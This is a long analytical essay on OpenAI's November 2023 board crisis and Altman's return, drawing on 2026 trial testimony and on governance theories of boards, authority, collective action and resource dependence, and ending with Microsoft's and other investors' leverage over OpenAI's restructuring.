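Toner testified that the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She said she had grown used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Zilis, who was also a director then, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's.

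McCauley had been cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but she said it depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Senior staff were also telling them about a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

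Murati's testimony was more mixed. She said Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. But she also said she wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that the board had relied partly on her criticism. She may have wanted the directors to restrain Altman without removing him, though this is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's recollection that he and Murati had long discussed removal.

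Murati also said under oath that Altman had wrongly assured her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism. This strengthens the memo's claim about the safety review, since she was describing what Altman had told her. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the facts were as Musk's lawyer described them.

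Altman disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The witnesses against him agreed with one another, but they were not fully independent. Sutskever got much of his information from Murati, and the directors got much of theirs from Sutskever. Toner and Zilis's testimony about ChatGPT does not have this problem, because they were describing their own experiences as directors.

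Toner said the directors talked of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. No single incident explains the dismissal. ChatGPT had launched about a year earlier, so the launch cannot have triggered the vote, though it may have made the directors more willing to believe Sutskever.

### Why a chief executive might keep a board uninformed

A chief executive may tell the board little because the directors could use the information against him. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this problem. In the model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also overrule him more easily. An independent board is more willing to overrule him, which gives him a reason to withhold information. Shareholders may therefore be better off with a friendlier board.

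In the model, a company has to choose one project. The chief executive knows which set of projects is relevant, and the board can identify the best one only if it knows this too. He decides whether to tell the board. The board then decides how closely to monitor him, which determines the probability that it takes over the decision. If it doesn't take over, it can still give advice. The chief executive prefers a slightly different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and he values being in control.

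Under these assumptions, as Adams and Ferreira (2005) showed in a working-paper version, he shares his information only if

V₀ − V₁ ≥ I × V₁ × (b − V₁)

V₀ measures how far off the choice of project is likely to be without informed advice, and V₁ measures the same thing with that advice, so the left side is the value of the advice. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and I × V₁ is how much more likely the board is to take over once it has the information. The last bracket is what the chief executive loses if the board takes over, which is the value of control, b, minus a small gain because an informed board chooses more accurately.

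Suppose V₀ is 1/12, V₁ is 1/36 and b is 4 + 1/36. The model gives these values of V₀ and V₁ if the chief executive's preferred project is 1/12 away from the shareholders'. If we multiply every payoff by 36 to remove most of the fractions, the advice is worth 2 points to the chief executive, and he loses 144 points if he loses control of the decision.

If the board is fully independent, sharing information raises the probability of a takeover from about 0.7% to 3.5%, an increase of 1/36. The chief executive's expected loss is 144 ÷ 36 = 4 points, which is more than the advice is worth, so he says nothing. With independence of 0.25, the expected loss is only 1 point, and he shares. He switches at 0.5, where the expected loss equals the value of the advice. When only he has the information, shareholders lose about 1.2 points from poor choices with a board at 0.5 and 3.2 points with a fully independent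 one, so they would do better with the friendlier board.

The timing at OpenAI fits this model badly. When ChatGPT came out, the board still had nine members and, according to Sutskever, Altman had enough friends on it to be safe. Under the model, he should therefore have been willing to tell the directors about the launch. Perhaps he did not think it important, or was in the habit of acting without them. The model also covers only withholding information, whereas some witnesses accused Altman of saying things that were untrue.

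Adams and Ferreira's model is better at explaining what happened once the directors had another source of information. It allows for some chance that a board learns the facts without the chief executive's help. In their example, a board that knows the facts is five times as likely to take over as one that does not. Murati and Sutskever gave OpenAI's independent directors information that Altman had not given them, and the directors used it against him.

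A chief executive can also try to change who sits on the board. Adams and Ferreira leave this out of their model, though they cite earlier work on how management's power to remove directors affects a board's behaviour. Altman had reportedly pushed Hoffman out, and he discussed Toner's departure and looked for new directors. The empty seats were still unfilled in November, and only the board could fill them.

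### Concentrated power and office politics

The secret memo and the conflicting messages both look like office politics. March, whose theory of coalitions helps to explain the founders' dispute, thought politics arose from conflicting goals. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) argued in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* that conflict leads to politics only when a chief executive holds most of the power.

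Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied eight private microcomputer companies near San Francisco in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing fast. They interviewed all 52 members of the top management teams and traced one major decision at each company. The executives also rated, from 0 to 10, how much influence each colleague had and how often they formed alliances. The researchers defined politics as often covert ways of gaining influence, such as withholding information or lobbying in private, and did not count open argument.

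| | Four companies with the most concentrated power | Other four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's power score | 9.1 to 9.6 | 7.5 to 8.9 |
| Lead over the next most powerful executive | 2.3 to 3.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Frequency of alliances | 4.5 to 5.2 | 3.2 to 4.4 |
| What happened next | Two closed, two had flat or slightly falling sales | Sales grew strongly or the company went public |

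At a company given the pseudonym Alpha, the president preferred to give out partial information in one-to-one meetings. His vice-presidents responded by holding "outlaw" staff meetings, where they pieced together what each had heard. At Forefront, where the president shared power, executives argued in front of everyone, so fiercely that some found it insulting.

The study covers only eight companies, and Eisenhardt and Bourgeois drew their theory from the same cases they used to support it. The two groups are also close on some measures. The highest power score in the second group was 8.9, and the lowest in the first was 9.1. Executives who resented their boss may have exaggerated both his power and the politics around him. Poor performance could also be a cause rather than a result, since one company had hired a forceful chief executive because it was already doing badly. The best evidence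 against this is from Omicron, a company where politics declined after an easygoing chief executive replaced a domineering one, and sales then rose by 50%.

Alpha closely resembles the OpenAI described in the memo. In both companies, executives complained that the chief executive told different people different things, and some of them compared notes without his knowledge. But nobody has measured how power was distributed among OpenAI's executives in 2023, so the central claim about concentrated power has not been tested at OpenAI.

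The alliances also differed from those in Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's study, where executives in political teams kept the same allies whatever the issue and usually chose people of similar age or rank, or with offices nearby. Sutskever sided with directors he seldom met and turned against Brockman, who had negotiated alongside him in 2017. OpenAI, which investors valued at $86 billion, was also not failing commercially, whereas the more political microcomputer companies in the study were.

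The vice-presidents at Alpha had no vote on the president's job, and they won only some information and regular staff meetings from him. Sutskever was both an executive and a director, so his complaints could lead to a dismissal.

### A rushed decision

Sutskever, who was one of the directors, testified that the process was rushed because they were inexperienced "in board matters".

The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents for the board that took over after Altman's return. According to the summary that OpenAI published in 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the previous directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded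 that they were within their rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI had an interest in this result, since it had already reinstated Altman, and it published only a summary. Even so, parts of the summary favour the old board. WilmerHale found that the board's November announcement accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman. The finding on safety is also compatible with the testimony about the safety review, because the directors could worry that Altman was misleading people about such reviews without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

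Altman's critics moved quickly because they expected him to break up their majority if he found out about it. They had four of the six votes, so losing one would have ended that majority. Consulting more of the executives named in the memo, or letting Altman answer it, would have meant taking that risk.

The directors gave much less thought to people who had no vote on the board. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever said he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

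## How Altman returned within five days

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, which it had the legal right and enough votes to do. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. They gave up their seats, without being outvoted or removed, after almost the entire staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

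### Friday and Saturday

On the Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would be interim chief executive and said the board anticipated "a seamless transition". Brockman was to step down as chair of the board but keep his job, but he resigned. So did Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two leaders of the work on GPT-4, according to SemiAnalysis. Pachocki left even though, in Sutskever's account, he was one of the people Altman had told conflicting things.

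The directors had not consulted any of OpenAI's investors, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not contest the decision in public that day. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed "to Mira and the team".

Altman and Brockman reportedly took their case to the staff. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account of the calls is second-hand, and it is unclear how many employees they reached. The directors gave little explanation for their decision. SemiAnalysis noted that they had not explained themselves even inside the company, and Nadella later testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement.

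On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman. Many posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several with hearts.

Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A mission to benefit humanity does not logically require the company to survive. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not consider this such a case.

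The board's plan depended heavily on Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to that decision. Toner said in the same testimony that Murati was waiting to learn which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Toner had reason to blame someone else for the board's failure, but Murati's messages from the next two days show her working for Altman's return.

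### The call with Anthropic

That weekend, probably on Saturday, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered a call on which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, expressed excitement about the idea but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what these were. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

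Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the proposal and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner objected as soon as the deposition became public. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes a post in which she denied making the call happen and disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger.

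Toner confirmed in court in 2026 that the board had discussed a merger and the possibility of making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. Her testimony does not contradict her post, because a director can think an option worth considering without supporting it. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, may have mistaken interest for support. As for who started the talks, The Information reported in 2023, citing one person with direct knowledge, that OpenAI's board approached Amodei to recruit him and that he quickly declined the job.

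### Sunday night

By Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, negotiating his return. He texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new arrangement for the board. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours. When he asked for a hint of how the board's meeting was going, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. He offered to walk away if that would help.

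Murati had told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. As interim chief executive, she would ordinarily have had the power to hire people, so the board had given her the means to undo its decision. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to look into Altman's dismissal.

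Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to run a new research team. According to Courthouse News, he later testified that he had feared a mass departure from OpenAI and wanted to keep the two men from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft's own products depended on OpenAI's technology, so if the people who made it were going to leave, Nadella wanted them at Microsoft.

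The offer changed what staff could threaten. On Friday, an employee who objected could resign and look for work, but by Monday morning the whole company could, at least in principle, resign together and continue under the same leaders. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI invited them to "come run with us".

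### The letter

The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November. The signatories told the directors that they could not work with people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They called on the whole board to resign and reinstate Altman, and warned that they might otherwise go to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

The reported number of signatories rose through the day. Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow* gave about 500 of 700 employees, and The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman's Shock Firing* gave roughly 650 of 700. Later reports put the total above 700 and the workforce at about 770. A Financial Times article, which ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, reported that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end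 of the day.

Murati's name was first on the petition. Early that morning she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign", because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Sutskever also posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. According to the Financial Times, staff had pressed him all weekend to switch.

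Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats on Friday, which left four directors. After Sutskever reversed his position, the other three could still outvote him. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said the three were prepared to find out whether employees would really quit. Murati had already warned Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone left.

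Investors also pressured the board. Some explored legal action, though a nonprofit's board did not answer to them. Others considered marking their OpenAI holdings down to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money and seemed designed to make the directors resign. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

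### Decisions the board could not carry out

Altman said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. Musk's lawyer played the clip at the trial (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, offered an explanation for failures of this kind in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the people who receive it treat it as governing what they do, whatever the rank of the person who gave it.

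Barnard held that people accept an order only when four conditions are met: they understand it, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose, believe it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to carry it out. Most orders fall into what he called a zone of indifference, where people comply without asking whether they agree. Employees, for example, expect to be told which project to work on and do not weigh each assignment against the company's purpose.

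A change of chief executive usually falls into that zone for most staff, and Sutskever had expected this one to. But for many employees, the order to work for someone other than Altman failed at least two of Barnard's conditions, because they thought it would wreck the organisation and it threatened the value of their shares. The order was also hard to understand, since the board gave no examples of what Altman had done.

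Barnard's theory can become circular. If an order has authority whenever people obey it, saying the board lacked authority only repeats that people did not obey. His four conditions are more useful, because an observer could have checked them before the dismissal. The directors could have asked how staff would see the company's purpose without Altman, and they knew, or could have known, that staff were about to sell shares.

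*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, uses differences in information to explain how one party can keep the right to decide while another gains real authority. In their model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, have to choose a project. Some projects are disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. Each can spend effort to find out which projects are good. If the principal finds out, it chooses its own favourite. If only the agent finds out and their interests overlap enough, the principal approves the agent's recommendation, which gives the agent real authority.

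Suppose a board finds out enough to decide for itself in 20% of cases, and managers have identified a good project in 75% of cases. Managers then decide 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, even though the board has the final say over everything. In the remaining 20%, nobody knows enough and nothing happens. A board that looked into more cases would decide more often, but its managers would put less effort into finding good projects because it would overrule them more.

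The model describes OpenAI quite well until Sutskever's memo gave the directors information of their own and they overruled the chief executive. In the model, their decision would have stood, because a project goes ahead once an informed principal has chosen it. But OpenAI's directors needed about 770 other people to make their choice of a new chief executive work.

| Decision | What the board could do alone | What it needed from others |
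|---|---|---|
| Replace Altman | Dismiss him, appoint Murati and then Shear | Staff willing to work for the replacement |
| Demote Brockman | Take away his seat and the chair | His agreement to stay, which he refused |
| Merge with Anthropic | Open talks | Anthropic's agreement |
| Refuse the staff's demands | Stay in office | Researchers to run the company, and Microsoft's computing power |
| Choose its successors | Appoint them | Candidates whom Altman and the staff would accept |

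More people might have accepted the decision to fire Altman if the directors had published what they knew. But much of it had come from Murati, and they could hardly have used her screenshots without exposing her as the source. She would not defend the decision, and although she had the most convincing evidence against Altman, she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return.

### From a few signatures to 747

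A figure like 97% can overstate how much people agree, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that each person will join a collective action once a certain number of others have joined. That number, the person's threshold, depends on the risks of acting when few others do as well as on what the person wants.

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot alone, a second will riot once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on up to a person who needs 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person instead needed two others to riot first, only the first person would riot, because nobody would join a single rioter. The two crowds have almost identical members, but an observer would conclude that the first was a mob and the second contained a single troublemaker.

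The same arithmetic can produce the total on the OpenAI letter. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| People | Sign once this many others have signed | Total signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 270 | 300 | 570 |
| 177 | 550 | 747 |
| 23 | Never | 747 |

In this company, only 20 people would sign regardless of what their colleagues did. If the next 80 wanted to see 25 names first instead of 20, the letter would stall at 20 signatures and the board could ignore it. The final count is therefore weak evidence of how strongly most signatories felt.

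Several things probably lowered OpenAI employees' thresholds for signing the letter. Saturday night's messages had already shown them that most of their colleagues supported Altman. Microsoft's offer made signing less risky, since anyone the board dismissed for it could go there. Murati's name at the top also mattered, because Granovetter allowed for some participants influencing people more than others, and the board itself had put her in charge three days earlier. Other senior managers also signed, so many employees were following their own bosses.

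The number of signatures would have risen through the day even if all 747 people had decided independently and signed when they woke up and read the letter. The rising count therefore does not prove that people signed because others had. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing the order in which people signed and what each of them had seen. Employees' own accounts are better evidence, and some employees do mention pressure.

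### Why people signed

Signing the letter meant endorsing the board's resignation, Altman's return and a threat to leave. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the directors should resign but did not sign. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that one of Aschenbrenner's objections was that the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. Others may have shared his doubts and signed anyway.

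The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the beginning of December. The buyers had not yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that he would return.

When Microsoft was considering hiring the whole company, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Heath (2026) found the exchange in the court record and reported it in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. The $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of roughly 770 people, though early employees must have held far more than recent hires.

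Microsoft had promised only verbally to match staff's pay, and one employee doubted that it would ever compensate them for lost equity, according to Business Insider interviews relayed by Sohail in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that another employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that a great deal of money and equity was at stake. These remarks establish that a financial motive existed, but Business Insider spoke to only a handful of anonymous people, so we can't tell how common it was.

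Sutskever is a partial counterexample, because he voted for the dismissal even though his vested shares were worth about $4 billion. He testified that he "was not concerned" that weekend about losing them.

The best evidence of loyalty to Altman is the resignations of people such as Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor. Signing the staff letter was a much smaller sacrifice. Most staff would also have lost money by opposing Altman, so we can't tell from a signature whether someone was loyal or just wanted the share sale to go through.

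Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign the letter. That pressure must have grown with the number of signatures. By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and they could expect to be working for Altman again within days. Social pressure explains the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred.

The board gave employees only a vague announcement to weigh against Altman's account, and the employees' letter attacked the "process" the directors had followed. A better explanation might have made some people hesitate to sign. But Murati and Sutskever both signed knowing the board's reasons, many of which Sutskever had written down.

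Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, testified that she signed the threat to join Microsoft because she feared that OpenAI's staff would end up there if Altman didn't return. She expected Microsoft to be even less devoted to safety. Business Insider's report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her as saying that his return seemed "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

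Campbell was a witness for Musk and had left OpenAI in 2024 after it dissolved her team, so she had some reason to play down her support for Altman. However, Sutskever, whose interests were different, gave almost the same explanation. Unlike loyalty or admiration, fear of collapse could also move people who distrusted Altman. It is probably the most widely shared of these motives, though for anyone with shares it is hard to separate from financial interest.

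The fear of collapse was also self-reinforcing. The danger came mainly from staff threatening to leave, and each new signature increased it. Once 500 colleagues had signed, even an employee who would have been content to work for Shear at an intact OpenAI had good reason to sign, because that was no longer an option.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. One former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". DailyAI reported that staff were prepared to leave but would have preferred other AI start-ups to Microsoft. Where they went hardly mattered to the board, since OpenAI would have lost them either way. Fortune (2023) credited the threatened exodus and Nadella's job guarantee with ending the standoff.

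### The bargain over the new board

Altman could not remove the remaining directors, so he still needed their consent to return. This gave them something to bargain with on Tuesday 21 November, even though they could not keep the staff.

That day Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. GeekWire published the names after the court released an unredacted version of the thread. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested the games executive Bing Gordon, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation. Scott offered to quit Microsoft for six months and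 take a seat himself, but added that he was not really serious.

By evening Altman had proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a software executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and the choice too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it because he wanted to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

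Altman's reluctance suggests that Summers was a concession to the outgoing directors. Keeping D'Angelo on the board may have been another, since Toner testified that Altman had asked the board in April 2023 whether D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest. The old directors also got an independent review of the events, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a board seat. Altman got his job back, the departure of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, and a board chair he already knew well.

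McCauley worried that Taylor, the new chair, would be partial to Altman. She testified that Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the dismissal, and she recalled that Taylor himself had raised his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Campbell complained that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella answered that he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

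Musk's lawyers argued that the texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports both accounts. Greene and Gordon never joined the board, and Desmond-Hellmann joined four months later. But Summers got a seat over Smith's objection, so Microsoft's executives could not veto every candidate. The settlement also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board, according to messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

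At the trial, Altman's lawyer had him confirm that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally correct. The directors used their formal control to the end, but over the weekend they had lost the ability to use it as they wanted.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised review and in December 2023 chose WilmerHale to conduct it. Both got their board seats through the settlement that reinstated Altman, so they shared OpenAI's interest in a finding that he could stay. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

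WilmerHale's two main findings were that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings are compatible, and together they imply that the directors were free to dismiss Altman or keep him. The new directors endorsed the decision to rehire him and Brockman, and in March 2024 they announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

OpenAI announced safeguards at the same time, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told journalists that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith". This finding was not explicit in the published summary.

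Desmond-Hellmann joined the board along with Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. With Altman, they brought the board to seven directors. D'Angelo was the only one of the seven who had voted to dismiss Altman.

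## How Microsoft and other investors gained influence over OpenAI

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board when it helped bring Altman back in November 2023. Its influence came from the money and computing power it had supplied since 2019, and from the rights OpenAI had granted it in return. Over the next three years, OpenAI found other suppliers and investors, who set their own terms.

### Thirteen billion dollars and no vote

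Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and in 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion. At the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have made its early technology powerful without a large investor. He replied that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat" and that without funding there was "no big computer", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

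The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so Microsoft's investment gave it no say in who ran OpenAI. Microsoft protected itself through contracts. Under these contracts, OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and paid Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft could build OpenAI's technology into its own products and sell access to the models.

Microsoft could earn only a limited return on its investment. In January 2023 Brad Smith, its president, sent the company's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. According to GeekWire, a footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would bring the figure to about $191 billion after four years. Nadella confirmed the numbers in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

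Nadella worried about relying on OpenAI before he committed most of this money. In April 2022 he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM's first personal computer, launched in 1981, used an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and IBM let Microsoft license the system to other manufacturers. Competitors soon sold compatible machines, and Microsoft made more from the personal computer than IBM did.

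He testified that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he wanted rights to the resulting technology so that the company could keep building its own expertise.

### Power as the other side's dependence

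The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a general account of relationships like this one in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He rejected the idea that power is an attribute of a person, as Jaquette explains in the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*. For Emerson, power exists only between particular parties, and it equals the other party's dependence:

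Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of computing power, gets 90 of them from one cloud company, and could quickly replace 20 of those 90. If the company cut it off, the laboratory would be 70 units short, so it would concede a lot to the company to avoid this. If the laboratory later buys only 50 units from the company and could quickly replace 40, it would be only 10 units short if cut off. The company would then have much less power over the laboratory, even if it were as large as before.

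Two parties can both depend heavily on each other. Emerson called a relationship balanced when the two sides depend on each other equally, but each can still extract a lot from the other. When one side depends more, it can improve its position by wanting less of what the stronger party supplies, finding other sources, making its own contribution more valuable to the stronger party, or denying the stronger party alternatives. Weaker parties usually deny alternatives by forming a coalition, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave together.

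Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended this reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their resource dependence theory, an organisation tends to comply with outsiders who control something it needs. It depends most on a supplier when the resource is important, the supplier can decide who gets it and on what terms, and there are few alternatives. A resource can be important because the organisation spends a lot on it or cannot function without it. Electricity, for example, is a small part of most offices' budgets, but they cannot operate without it.

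Managers try to reduce such dependence, or at least make it predictable. They may line up several suppliers, sign long contracts, buy the supplier, or offer it a board seat so that it has a reason to support them. They may also lobby for different laws.

In 2022, OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft by all three of Pfeffer and Salancik's tests. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, but its licence gave it some protection. In a podcast interview, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer treated this as evidence of control. Nadella testified that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its stake in the AI under development if OpenAI had imploded.

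When applying the theory, it is fairer to judge each side's dependence by what it could have obtained elsewhere before the negotiation than by who gave way. Inferring dependence from who gave way is an easy mistake, and it makes dependence seem to explain every result.

### What a declaration of AGI would have changed

OpenAI's strongest contractual leverage over Microsoft was a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI. OpenAI could therefore have declared AGI and cut Microsoft off from its best models just as they became most valuable. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

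OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. According to Not For Private Gain, the exclusion mattered to the nonprofit because it left open the possibility that OpenAI would not commercialise AGI at all if that best served humanity.

It would have been risky for OpenAI to use the clause while it depended on Microsoft for computing power, because it would still have needed somewhere to run the new system. But the clause was still useful as a threat, and Microsoft had good reason to want it changed. Microsoft got the chance when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure.

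### The restructuring as a bargain

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become an ordinary public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would have no more power than any other minority shareholder. The nonprofit would spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted to raise far more capital than before, and the old structure capped what investors could earn.

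On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to other investors. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if, by the end of the year (or early 2026 in some circumstances), OpenAI changed how it divided its profits, and $10 billion if it did not. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out these terms. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) reports that an earlier funding round had given OpenAI two years to restructure.

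OpenAI therefore stood to lose up to $20 billion if it missed the deadline, which gave leverage to anyone who could delay the restructuring. An attorney general, for instance, could have delayed it by keeping a lawsuit going into 2026, even without winning. SoftBank also had leverage, but it already owned part of OpenAI, so leaving the company short of money would have hurt SoftBank too.

SoftBank's published condition covered how profits would be divided but not who would appoint the directors. A compromise was possible because OpenAI could give investors ordinary shares while leaving the nonprofit in charge of the board.

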